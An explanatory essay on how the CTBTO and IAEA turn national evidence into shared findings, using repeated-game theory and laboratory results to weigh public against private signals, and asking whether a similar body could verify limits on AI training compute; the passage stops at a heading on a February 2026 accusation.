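# International Monitoring Bodies as a Source of Shared Findings, and Whether One Could Work for AI

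## National intelligence, shared findings and the bodies that produce them

An international monitoring body collects and reports evidence on whether states are keeping an agreement, but does not itself punish those that break it. Governments have mostly set up such bodies for weapons, where each side has reason to fear that the other is cheating. Two of the best known, both based in Vienna, are the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which watches for nuclear explosions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Some people would like a similar body for artificial intelligence. The policy researcher Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, counts Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a possible model.

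States have an older way of checking on one another, through their own intelligence services. A small example shows where this falls short.

Suppose four states have agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons, and three of them, A, B and C, are watching the fourth, D. One night the ground shakes near D's old test site. A has a sensitive seismometer just across the border, and its analysts read the record as an explosion. B has no instrument close enough to detect anything. C picks up a faint tremor that could be a blast or a small earthquake. None of the three knows what the other two recorded.

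Each of them holds a private signal, meaning evidence about another state's conduct that only it sees. The three signals disagree, although nobody has lied and no instrument has failed. If A accuses D, B has only A's word to go on, and A may not want to show its record because that would reveal how good its sensors are. If A instead resumes testing in response, B sees a treaty partner break the agreement for no apparent reason.

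Careful observers would quite often disagree about whether a breach had occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three states detects a real breach 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then detect it in about 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and all three would miss it in about 1%. In the other 48%, at least one state would detect a breach that at least one other missed. Real detection systems are less independent than that, since a large explosion is easier for every state to detect, so the true rate of disagreement is probably lower, though not zero.

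If the four states shared a seismic station whose feed reached every capital at the same moment, its record would be a public signal, meaning evidence that every party sees and knows the others see. If A instead telephoned B and C separately and described its own seismogram, all three would have the same information, but B would not know that C had it too, and so could not count on C to join a protest. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, as happens when it is announced to a full room.

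A public signal can still be wrong. The shared station might report an explosion when the cause was an earthquake, which is a false alarm. Or D might fire a device so small that the tremor is lost in the background noise, which is a missed breach. With a given set of instruments, the operators can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If they flag fainter tremors, they will catch more small explosions but also flag more earthquakes. Sharing the station doesn't prevent either error, but it does mean that all four governments start from the same record.

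Governments that have the same data may still disagree about what it means. A monitoring body can aim to give them shared data without trying to bring them to the same conclusion.

### Four jobs

People often use "monitoring" or "verification" to refer to four different jobs. The first is collecting data by running stations, visiting plants and taking samples. The second is interpreting the data, such as deciding whether a tremor was a bomb or whether a gap in a uranium account is a bookkeeping error or a theft. The third is publishing, which includes choosing who receives the raw record, who receives only the conclusion, and how soon. The fourth is responding, which could mean protesting, imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty.

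Different people can do each of these, as happened with Iran. In Wasil's account, whistleblowers exposed a secret Iranian nuclear programme in the early 2000s, and IAEA inspectors went in to collect evidence. The agency judged that Iran had violated its obligations and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council imposed the economic sanctions that followed, since the IAEA has no authority to punish anyone. The inspectors' evidence would have been just as good if the Council had done nothing, so a complaint that a monitoring body "failed" may be about governments that had the evidence and chose not to act on it.

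### The two organisations in Vienna

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. The CTBTO checks compliance with a worldwide network of instruments that pick up the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of an explosion. The network detects only explosions, so a state could enrich uranium or design a warhead without being detected by it. In July 2026 the CTBTO (2026) reported that 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 of them had ratified it. It had a budget of about $130 million a year and a staff of nearly 300. It also counted nuclear tests on only 10 occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. It is hard to say how much of that drop the treaty caused, because the Soviet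 Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992.

The organisation that the treaty describes does not formally exist yet. The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed the treaty either. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia gave the American failure to ratify as its reason.

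In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission operates in Vienna. The signatories created it on 19 November 1996 to prepare the verification system and encourage states to ratify, and its secretariat started work the following March. Much of the system already runs. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations at the end of that year, out of a planned 321, including some in China and the United States, neither of which has ratified. Until the treaty enters into force, no state can demand an on-site inspection or invoke the rule that would oblige another state to answer its questions about a suspicious event within 48 hours. Nor is there yet an Executive Council, the group of member states that would rule on inspection requests and review the results.

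The IAEA is older and has a firmer legal footing. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957 after 18 ratifications, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*. The agency's purposes under the Statute are to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that its help does not serve military ends. The second purpose led to safeguards, the declarations, inspections and measurements that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna* (2026) puts the membership at 181 states in September 2026. That month the agency's General Conference agreed to admit Timor-Leste as the 182nd, according to RTP's *Timor-Leste adere à Convenção sobre Munições de Fragmentação* (2026).

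The IAEA inspects countries under safeguards agreements, whether or not they are members of the agency. States conclude these agreements mostly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, requires them of states without such weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states but had only 180 members, so at least ten of those states were not members. Its staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections that year at over 1,300 facilities.

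Both organisations have rules to keep any single government from steering the evidence. Staff may not take instructions from outside, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But neither body is independent of governments as a group. The IAEA's Statute places the Director General, who heads the staff, under the control of the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states.

The two organisations differ mainly in who does the judging. Under Article IV of the test ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, the data centre in Vienna must give every party all its data, raw and processed, with "each State Party taking responsibility for the use" of them. Signatories already receive these data, and within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion they all get an estimate of its location, time, size and depth. Each government then decides for itself whether a state is guilty, without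 a verdict from anyone in Vienna.

The IAEA can also issue a finding, a formal statement about whether a state has complied, as distinct from the data behind it. The procedure is in Article XII of its Statute, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), printed in English. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

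IAEA inspectors supply the evidence, but the governments on the agency's Board make the finding, and on most questions a simple majority of those voting is enough. The test ban organisation would also make some judgements if its treaty came into force. Its Executive Council would review inspection reports, the full conference of parties could suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures, and either could take an urgent case to the United Nations. For now, every government has the same data after a suspicious tremor but no official text that interprets it, whereas a vote of the IAEA's Board produces a single text that other governments can cite and the accused state can challenge.

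### National technical means

Neither organisation replaces national intelligence. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, sensors and other technical collection when it uses them to check a treaty. A's seismometer in the example above would count. Article IV of the test ban treaty, in the CTBTO's published text, lets parties use information from such systems, provided that they respect international law and the sovereignty of other states, and forbids parties to interfere with one another's systems. Parties may still shield sensitive sites that are unrelated to the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, a state could base an inspection request entirely on its own information.

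A monitoring body therefore adds a public signal without replacing states' private ones. States like B, with few sensors of their own, probably gain the most. A great power gains less new information and can always weigh the shared finding against its own.

Something similar is happening now with the nuclear test ban. President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Yet the CTBTO's July 2026 factsheet names North Korea as the only country to have tested this century. Trump and the CTBTO could both be sincere if the alleged explosions were too small for the CTBTO's network to detect. Governments without access to the American evidence have no direct way to check the accusation.

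An agreement on AI would also need something outsiders could check. One candidate is compute, the processing power or total number of calculations used to train or run an AI model. States might cap the compute in any one training run, the long calculation that creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Or they might allow large runs only in declared data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool the thousands of chips involved. Wasil describes two further ideas: tracking advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, and banning research on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) outside a single international laboratory.

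## Why a shared finding supports restraint better than separate national readings

Under a limit on nuclear tests or training runs, each state gives up something it could gain today. A state will probably keep its promise if it expects to lose more later from a breach than it would gain now. The expected loss depends on whether other states would notice the breach and what they would do about it. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat.

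Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play a version of it in a laboratory. On a scale where a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and a round of mutual cheating is worth 0, their payoffs were roughly these, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.36, 1.36 |
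| A cheats | 1.36, −0.36 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get nothing. Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to each player per round, and each values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now (the discount factor). All future rounds of cooperation are then worth 9 in total (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on), so a player who would lose them by cheating has little reason to cheat for an extra 0.36 today.

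If each player can see exactly what the other did, they can rely on a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until a signal of a breach appears and then punishing the other player, either for a set time or for ever. In this game, punishing means cheating in return. With exact information, the threat is enough to deter cheating, so neither player has to carry it out.

### What false alarms cost

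Suppose the signal about each player's conduct is wrong 10% of the time, and both players see both signals. Even when both cooperate, at least one signal looks bad in 19% of rounds (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the players follow the strictest trigger strategy, in which one bad signal ends cooperation permanently, a false alarm will end it after about five rounds on average.

Let V be the strategy's average value per round, with later rounds weighted less according to the discount factor. The current round has a weight of 0.1 and is worth 1. The rest of the game has a weight of 0.9, and cooperation survives into it with probability 0.81. So V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81 × V, which gives V = 0.369. As Aoyagi and colleagues point out, this strategy yields only 0.369 of the full cooperative payoff. The players lose nearly two thirds of the agreement's value even though neither ever cheated.

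The players can do much better by being lenient. Suppose that after a round with a bad signal they draw lots in public, and end cooperation only one time in ten. The same calculation then gives about 0.85. Cheating still leaves a player worse off, because it raises the chance of a bad signal from 19% to 91%, and so the chance of a permanent breakdown from 1.9% to 9.1%. Since future cooperation is worth about 7.7, the expected loss is about 0.55, against a gain of 0.36. The players could also be forgiving, and return to cooperation after a period of punishment.

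Sharing a signal doesn't make it safe to act on every alarm. Governments that abandoned a treaty at the first suspicious seismogram would lose most of the treaty's value, even if they had all seen it.

### Why a state may ignore its own alarm

With private signals, the problem arises earlier, because a player may not want to punish at all. Suppose A sees only a signal about B, and B sees only a signal about A. Both plan to cooperate and to punish if they see a bad signal, and then A sees one.

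A expected B to cooperate, so a bad signal is most likely an error. If A had put the chance that B was cheating at 2%, a bad signal with a 10% error rate would raise it to only about 16%. If A was certain that B was cooperating, the signal would not change A's belief.

B doesn't know that A has seen anything. If A carries on as before, B will most likely do the same. But if A punishes, there is a 90% chance that B will receive a bad signal about A, which B will see as an unprovoked breach. B will then punish too, and A will have destroyed a working agreement over what was probably noise. A does better to say nothing and keep cooperating.

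B can follow this reasoning too. If A is going to ignore bad signals, B can cheat without being punished. So the two players can't both cooperate with certainty and also punish every bad signal, because neither would want to carry out the punishment.

When the signal is public, A may be just as sure that it is an error. But A knows that B has seen it too, and both have planned to stop cooperating when it appears. If A expects B to stop, A does better to stop too. A public signal can therefore support punishment even when nobody believes the accusation, because it gives the players a common moment to act. Real governments would presumably also want to believe that a breach had occurred before responding, but they too need to know whether others will join them.

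Cooperation is still possible when signals are private. In *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Matsushima (2004) proved that two very patient players can sustain it in the prisoner's dilemma without talking to each other, however inaccurate their signals, as long as their errors are independent. Takuo Sugaya later extended this kind of result to a very wide class of games.

These strategies are delicate, though. In one that Aoyagi and colleagues describe, each player chooses partly at random, and is more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one. For the payoffs above, the gap between those two probabilities has to be 36.5 percentage points. At exactly that gap, the other player does equally well by cheating or cooperating, and so is willing to randomise too. It is hard to imagine two governments settling on such a rule without discussing it.

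### Pooling five readings

More observers mean more chances to disagree. Suppose five states are watching a sixth that has not breached the agreement, and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading the evidence. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five correctly find no breach. In the other 41% of cases, at least one state believes it has caught a breach, and usually the other four do not.

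If all five rely on one shared reading instead, they no longer disagree, but the reading can still be wrong. In 10% of cases, all five see the same false alarm.

A monitoring body could do better by collecting all five readings and going with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. With signals that accurate, even permanent punishment would preserve about 0.87 of the full payoff in the two-player game, up from 0.37.

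The voting rule also matters. If the body declared a breach whenever any one of the five states saw one, it would raise a false alarm 41% of the time. If it required all five to agree, it would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss 41% of real breaches if each state had a 10% chance of missing a breach.

All this assumes that the errors are independent, and they often won't be. Five seismometers can all record the same odd earthquake, and five intelligence services may rely on the same defector. Suppose that a common cause misleads all five states one time in twenty, and that separate errors bring each state's total error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time rather than 0.9%, and permanent punishment preserves only about 0.53 of the full payoff. If the five always made the same mistakes, pooling would not improve accuracy.

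Pooling helps most when the observers see different things. *Collusion through Mediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Aoyagi, 2005) gives the example of a middle manager whose staff see how well the manager leads, while clients see the service and the boss sees the ideas. Together they may judge the whole job almost perfectly, though none of them could do so alone. Similarly, a state with good satellites and another with a seismometer near the border could complement each other.

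No way of sharing signals can make up for signals that contain too little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds even when a neutral mediator collects every signal and advises every player. In their formula, the largest gain from cheating that the players can deter is at most

√( δ ÷ (1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

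where δ is the discount factor, detectability measures how different the signals look when a player cheats, and payoff variance is how much that player's payoff varies in the course of play.

In the game above, cheating raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%. If cheating raised it only to 11%, detectability would be 6,400 times smaller, and the largest gain the players could deter would be 80 times smaller, other things being equal. Deterrence is also harder in larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that the information in the signals has to grow roughly in step with the number of players, unless the players are also more patient. A body that can barely detect a breach will therefore do little to support restraint, even if every member trusts it completely.

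### A third party that knows no more than the states

A shared body could offer more than better information. In *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Park (2009) removed that advantage from a model to see whether any other benefit would remain.

In the model, two countries have promised each other low trade barriers. Each can impose tariffs, which both can see, and can also protect its industries by hidden means. Neither observes the other's hidden barriers, but each gets a noisy private signal of them from its own trade results. Park compares this with American efforts to curb piracy in China, where each government may not know what the other really believes about how hard China is trying. Much of the American evidence in such disputes comes from companies that would rather not publish it.

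Park first supposes that the countries are on their own. A country that gets a bad signal imposes an open tariff, which starts a tariff war of a set length. Everyone can see the tariff, so everyone knows when punishment has started. But the country that starts the war gains at first, because it taxes imports while the other side's barriers are still low. It loses only later, when both have high tariffs.

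The war therefore has to last just long enough that a country has no reason to invent a violation or ignore a real one. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a country gains 3 by striking first and loses 1 in each period of the war that follows. It would profit by inventing a violation if the war lasted two periods, but if the war lasted four, it would lose by punishing a real violation and would keep quiet. It is willing to act on the evidence only if the war lasts exactly three periods, whether or not that length suits deterrence. Wars of that length do enough damage that, even under the best private scheme, the countries tolerate some hidden protection.

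Park then adds the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on real trade disputes. In the model, the WTO has the same signals as the two countries and doesn't combine them, so its judgements are no more accurate than theirs. It can't force either country to act and only tells each one whether to start punishing.

A shared finding from the WTO helps because the WTO collects no tariffs and so, Park assumes, has no reason to lie. The countries therefore don't have to set the length of the punishment to keep the accuser honest, and can choose whatever length deters hidden trade barriers at the lowest cost.

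If punishments are rare enough, the least costly option is also the mildest. The injured country imposes its tariff for one period, the accused country doesn't retaliate, and both then go back to low barriers. "Rare enough" means the chance of a punishment starting in a given period is below 25% when the discount factor is 0.5, or below about 13% when it is 0.9. Without the WTO this arrangement would fail, because each country would keep claiming to have found violations so that it could impose tariffs for a period without retaliation.

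When mild punishments are available, the countries can act on weaker evidence. In Park's numerical example, they punish more often than they would without the WTO, but each punishment does less harm, and they use less hidden protection. The benefit is largest when the signals are fairly accurate and almost disappears when they are very noisy. If the chance of a punishment starting exceeds a threshold somewhere between a third and a half, the countries can do no better than a permanent tariff war.

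Park also identifies two situations in which the private scheme fails completely. It fails when countries can retaliate almost at once, because a country then gains nothing by striking first and none is willing to start. It also fails when one country is much smaller than its partner. A small country's tariffs barely affect world prices, so it gains nothing from imposing them, and no tariff war, however long, would make it willing to report what it has seen.

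Arms control probably resembles these cases more than it resembles a dispute between equal trading partners. From the first day, economic sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, and many members of the test ban treaty are small. If the resemblance holds, national readings would be an even weaker basis for punishment in arms control than in Park's main model, and an outside ruling would matter more.

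A country might ignore the ruling. In the model, the other country learns of this one period later, and Park suggests two ways to respond. The countries could give up on the WTO and go back to private triggers, or they could start a permanent tariff war. Either threat can keep them compliant if they value the future enough. But going back to private triggers is a threat only if the countries were doing better with the WTO. At one level of noise in the numerical example, they do equally well either way, so they would lose nothing by going back. By the same reasoning, a great power that thinks it could manage nearly as well with its own satellites has little reason to accept a ruling it dislikes.

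In Park's model, countries act on a ruling. A vote by the IAEA's Board could serve the same purpose, since it gives other governments a definite moment to respond. The test ban organisation issues no verdict, so its data are a public signal, but the conclusions governments draw from them may not be. To use the data as a trigger, governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as a test, or at least expect one another to interpret the data the same way.

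### Could states just tell one another?

States might manage without a third party if each reported what it had seen. Two papers developed the theory behind this idea. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) studies firms that have secretly agreed to keep prices high, where each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' discounts. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) examines the same kind of game. Both papers prove what economists call "folk theorems", which show that patient enough players can sustain almost any outcome that beats what they would get without cooperating.

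The hard part is getting players to tell the truth. If A expects B to cooperate, A will assume a bad signal is an error and that reporting it would end the agreement needlessly. So A reports that all is well, and B, who can foresee this, is free to cheat. According to Aoyagi, honest reporting requires that a player's future payoff either not depend on that player's own report or depend on the other players' reports too.

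Honest reporting is much easier to get with three players than with two. Suppose that A, B and D have an agreement and A sees a bad signal about D. The others can punish D by transferring something from D to B. This doesn't change A's own future, so A has no reason to lie. If A and D are the only players, any punishment of D also changes A's future. A will be tempted to make up bad signals if it gains from the punishment, or to keep quiet about real ones if it loses.

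Having more players also makes it easier to identify who cheated, provided that cheating by different players leaves different patterns in the signals. The 1998 results for three or more players depend on a condition of this kind, which can fail if only one other player is watching a given player. The results for two players need other restrictions, on the payoffs and on how the players' errors are related. Compte showed that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome with help from delayed reporting.

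Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, found conditions under which players must communicate in order to cooperate. In their simplest example, each of two players receives a red or blue signal. The signals nearly always match if both players cooperate, but match only half the time if either cheats. Each player sees red half the time whatever happens, so a player's own signal contains no information about cheating, and cooperation is impossible without communication.

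The players announce their signals and cooperate for as long as the announcements match. After a mismatch, they stop cooperating for good. Lying doesn't help, because misreporting raises the chance of a mismatch from almost zero to one half. If the discount factor is above 0.5 and their actual signals match closely enough, the players get nearly the full cooperative payoff, even though no outsider checks their reports.

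The method works only because honest signals agree more closely when both players comply. Awaya and Krishna also reverse the example, so that the signals match when both players cheat and are unrelated otherwise. In that version, a player can cheat, announce red or blue at random, and produce exactly the same pattern as an honest player, so talking achieves nothing. States would therefore have to ask, before relying on comparing reports, whether a cheating state could invent reports that fit with everyone else's.

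Park doubts that direct communication between countries would work well in any case. A government is reluctant to accuse another of a violation that doesn't harm it, especially when the accusation will damage relations. Countries also rarely pay one another compensation. If they have to punish violations with tariffs instead, the accuser again gains or loses by accusing, and so again has a reason to be dishonest.

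A neutral mediator can ease that problem without observing anything itself. In Aoyagi's scheme, the mediator privately tells each player what to do in each round, and occasionally tells one of them to cheat. The other player can no longer dismiss a bad signal as an error, because the signal may well result from such an instruction. The mediator then compares that player's report of the signal with the instruction, and ends cooperation if they don't fit. An arms control body could not tell its members to cheat, but it could test their reports against facts it already knows.

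Businesses have used go-betweens to share information too. Aoyagi describes a trade journal that, between 1965 and 1995, privately asked the four big American carmakers for their production plans, published them, and then went back to each for revisions. Aoyagi and colleagues mention research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members worked hard to show one another their sales. Their effort suggests that private information wasn't enough. This supports the theory only indirectly, because researchers can't observe how the same cartels would have fared without sharing their sales figures.

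### What people did in the laboratory

The experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because its three versions differed only in what players knew. Computers at New York University paired subjects anonymously to play the game with the payoffs given above. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9, and when it ended, subjects moved on to a new partner. One group saw exactly what their partner had done. Another saw both players' signals, each wrong 10% of the time. The third group saw only the signal about their partner, with the same error rate.

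Each version had four sessions. The cooperation rates below come from the last four games of each session, when the subjects had some experience. A lenient strategy doesn't always punish a single bad signal, and a forgiving one returns to cooperation after punishing.

| | Exact information | Noisy public signals | Noisy private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
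| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Over all rounds, people cooperated more with public signals than with exact information, a statistically significant difference, but the equally large gap between public and private signals was not significant. In the first round, only the gap between public and private signals was significant. With only four sessions of each version, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 12 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that public and private signals work equally well.

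Still, people with private signals cooperated far more than a pessimistic reading of the theory would suggest. They also matched their partners' choices 66% of the time, which is more often than by chance. The rate was 71% under public signals and 72% under exact information.

They managed this by changing their strategies. With exact information, the most common cooperative strategies were to copy the partner's last move or to punish permanently after one breach. With public signals, about a fifth of subjects seem to have cooperated whatever happened, and others waited for two bad signals in a row and then punished for two rounds. With private signals, many kept a running count of good and bad signals, or waited for three bad ones in a row and then punished permanently. These rules are lenient, as they should be in theory when signals are noisy.

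But the subjects weren't using the delicate random strategy described earlier. With private signals, that strategy requires cooperation to be 36.5 percentage points more likely after a good signal than after a bad one. The measured difference averaged about 30 points across subjects.

The argument for ignoring a private alarm assumes that everyone expects cooperation. Subjects in the laboratory could not expect it, which may be one reason for their success. With private signals, 39% of first moves were cheating, so a bad signal in the first round was correct about 85% of the time, and subjects had good reason to believe it and act on it. The argument should apply best among states that mostly trust one another to comply, where a lone alarm is easy to dismiss. Between rivals who already suspect each other, private evidence may be enough to start a punishment, although the accused state and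 its friends may still see that punishment as an unprovoked breach.

These figures come from the 2015 working paper. In the abstract of the published paper, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) again report cooperation in all three versions, with more complex and more lenient strategies when signals are noisy. They add that this change in strategies reduces the damage from noise. The working paper's abstract also described strategies as less forgiving under private signals than under public ones, but that difference was never statistically significant, and the 2019 abstract leaves it out.

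The experiment weakens the prediction that private signals alone will destroy cooperation, at least between two players. It is less useful for judging larger groups, where the theory predicts more trouble. Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, in which people in groups of 6 or 14 met a different partner each round. They could see what their partner did, but not what happened in other pairs. Cooperation was possible in theory, but the groups could not sustain it. Later experiments of the same kind found that it survived only in very small groups.

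## How the nuclear test ban network gives every state the same data

In the laboratory, a public signal was a result that both players could see on a screen. The CTBTO has to produce such a signal from tremors, sounds and traces of gas, using instruments that belong to the governments it monitors. Its network, the International Monitoring System, uses four kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | Planned stations | What it picks up |
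|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Waves travelling through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at half the stations, gas |

That makes 321 stations, and 16 laboratories for radioactive samples bring the total to 337 facilities. As of February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of them as meeting its technical requirements.

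### From ground motion to bulletin

Suppose a state sets off a nuclear device in a tunnel under a mountain. The blast pushes the rock outwards and sends a compressional wave through the ground at about 8 kilometres a second. A seismic station 720 kilometres away detects it a minute and a half later. Slower shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side, arrive later. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves than an explosion does, so the ratio between the two kinds of wave is one of the main ways to distinguish them.

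The country that hosts a station owns and runs it, and could in principle alter its data. Each station therefore attaches a digital signature to its data, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the data afterwards. Signatures don't ensure that a station keeps sending data, and several Russian stations stopped doing so in 2019 after an accident at a missile test site.

The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the centre's methods. A program divides the average strength of the signal over a short time window by the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set level. This works for any kind of source because it doesn't depend on the shape of the wave, but it misses weak signals. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over a few kilometres.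 Adding their records together builds up the signal, while random noise partly cancels. With sixteen sensors, the signal can become up to four times stronger relative to the noise (the square root of 16), though the gain is smaller in practice.

A detection at a single station could have almost any cause, including a passing lorry, so the program next looks for a place and time that would explain detections at several stations. It does this in three stages and produces an automatic list of events. Analysts then correct the list, discard false events and add ones the program missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60% of its events began on the automatic list, and analysts found the rest. Every event in the bulletin has to meet fixed criteria, including detection by several stations.

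The data centre also screens the bulletin for events that are clearly natural. An event 50 kilometres down, for example, is far deeper than anyone can drill, and strong surface waves also point to an earthquake. An event may remain after screening because the centre has too little data to rule out an explosion, so its presence isn't an accusation. Governments can apply their own criteria instead. As Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, the treaty's Protocol leaves the final judgement to them and has no procedure for calculating the size of an explosion.

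The bulletin then goes to every signatory that wants it, along with the recordings behind it.

### Rules that turn data into a public signal

The parties have a right to all the data, including the archive, to which the treaty text published by the CTBTO gives them "equal, open, convenient and timely access". The data centre must also give its processing methods to any party that asks. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can therefore analyse the raw recordings itself.

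A state with a good seismometer outside the network can also add to the shared data by paying for the CTBTO's staff to certify the station. Any party can then ask the data centre to use that station's records during a dispute. A state could use this to share evidence that only it holds, provided that the evidence comes from an instrument rather than a spy.

A state that is still worried can ask the other state directly for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or send the question through the Executive Council. Under the treaty text in New Zealand Legislation's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* (1999), the Council has 24 hours to pass the question on, the accused state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to send the answer back. The Council must also tell every other party about the question and the reply, so an evasive answer would become common knowledge.

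The last resort is an on-site inspection. The requesting state can rely on the network's data, its own, or both, and the deadlines are short:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | The Director-General notifies the accused state |
| 24 hours | The Director-General sends the request to all other parties |
| 96 hours | The Executive Council votes |
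| 6 days | The inspectors arrive |
| 25 days after approval | The inspectors send a progress report, and carry on unless a majority of the whole Council votes to stop them |
| 60 days | The inspection ends, unless the Council grants up to 70 more days |

Speed is important because some of the best evidence doesn't last. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions release, has a half-life of about five days.

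An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour out of the Council's 51 members. That is more than a simple majority (26) but less than the two-thirds (34) that the Council needs for most other important decisions. Only votes in favour count, so 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining. The accuser and the accused can speak in the debate but cannot vote.

Once the Council approves an inspection, the accused state has to let the team in. It can still shield secrets unrelated to the inspection, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. The inspectors report facts, including how much access they got. To discourage frivolous requests, the Council can suspend a state's right to request inspections if the state abuses it.

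None of this is available yet, because these rights belong to "States Parties", and there will be none until the treaty enters into force. The conference of parties, which has to elect the Council, first meets within 30 days after that. The stations can run before then because each host has agreed to have one. But an inspection might have to go ahead against the wishes of the state concerned, and only a treaty in force can oblige a state to accept that.

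### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

The network has worked best on the six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out under a mountain at Punggye-ri. The CTBTO's magnitude estimates were roughly these:

| Date | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 |

Each extra point of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the last test shook the ground about 100 times as hard as the first. About 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded the 2006 test, about 60 recorded the 2009 test, more than 90 the 2013 test, and more than 100 the 2017 test. The number rose partly because the explosions were larger and partly because the network, which was still far from complete in 2006, had grown.

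Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but confirming that it was nuclear requires finding radioactive traces. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that could have come from North Korea. In 2013 a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after that year's test. The network found no conclusive traces of North Korea's other four tests.

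No major power disputed that these were nuclear tests. The UN Security Council responded to each one with a unanimous resolution, with China and Russia voting in favour every time. The theory in the previous section gives reason to hope for roughly this sequence, a clear public signal followed by a joint response.

North Korea was an easy case, though. It announced each test itself, so the seismic record was not the only evidence. The explosions were also large, and all of them took place at one site that seismologists soon knew well. Smaller events there were harder to interpret. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) considered whether weak tremors after the tests of February 2013 and January 2016 were aftershocks or hidden nuclear tests.

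The network's data can also help clear a state of suspicion. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared it with older recordings and found that it looked more like past earthquakes in the region than past Chinese tests. They had good signals from as far away as Alaska. The event now in dispute between the United States and China was about 100 times weaker.

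### The accusation of February 2026

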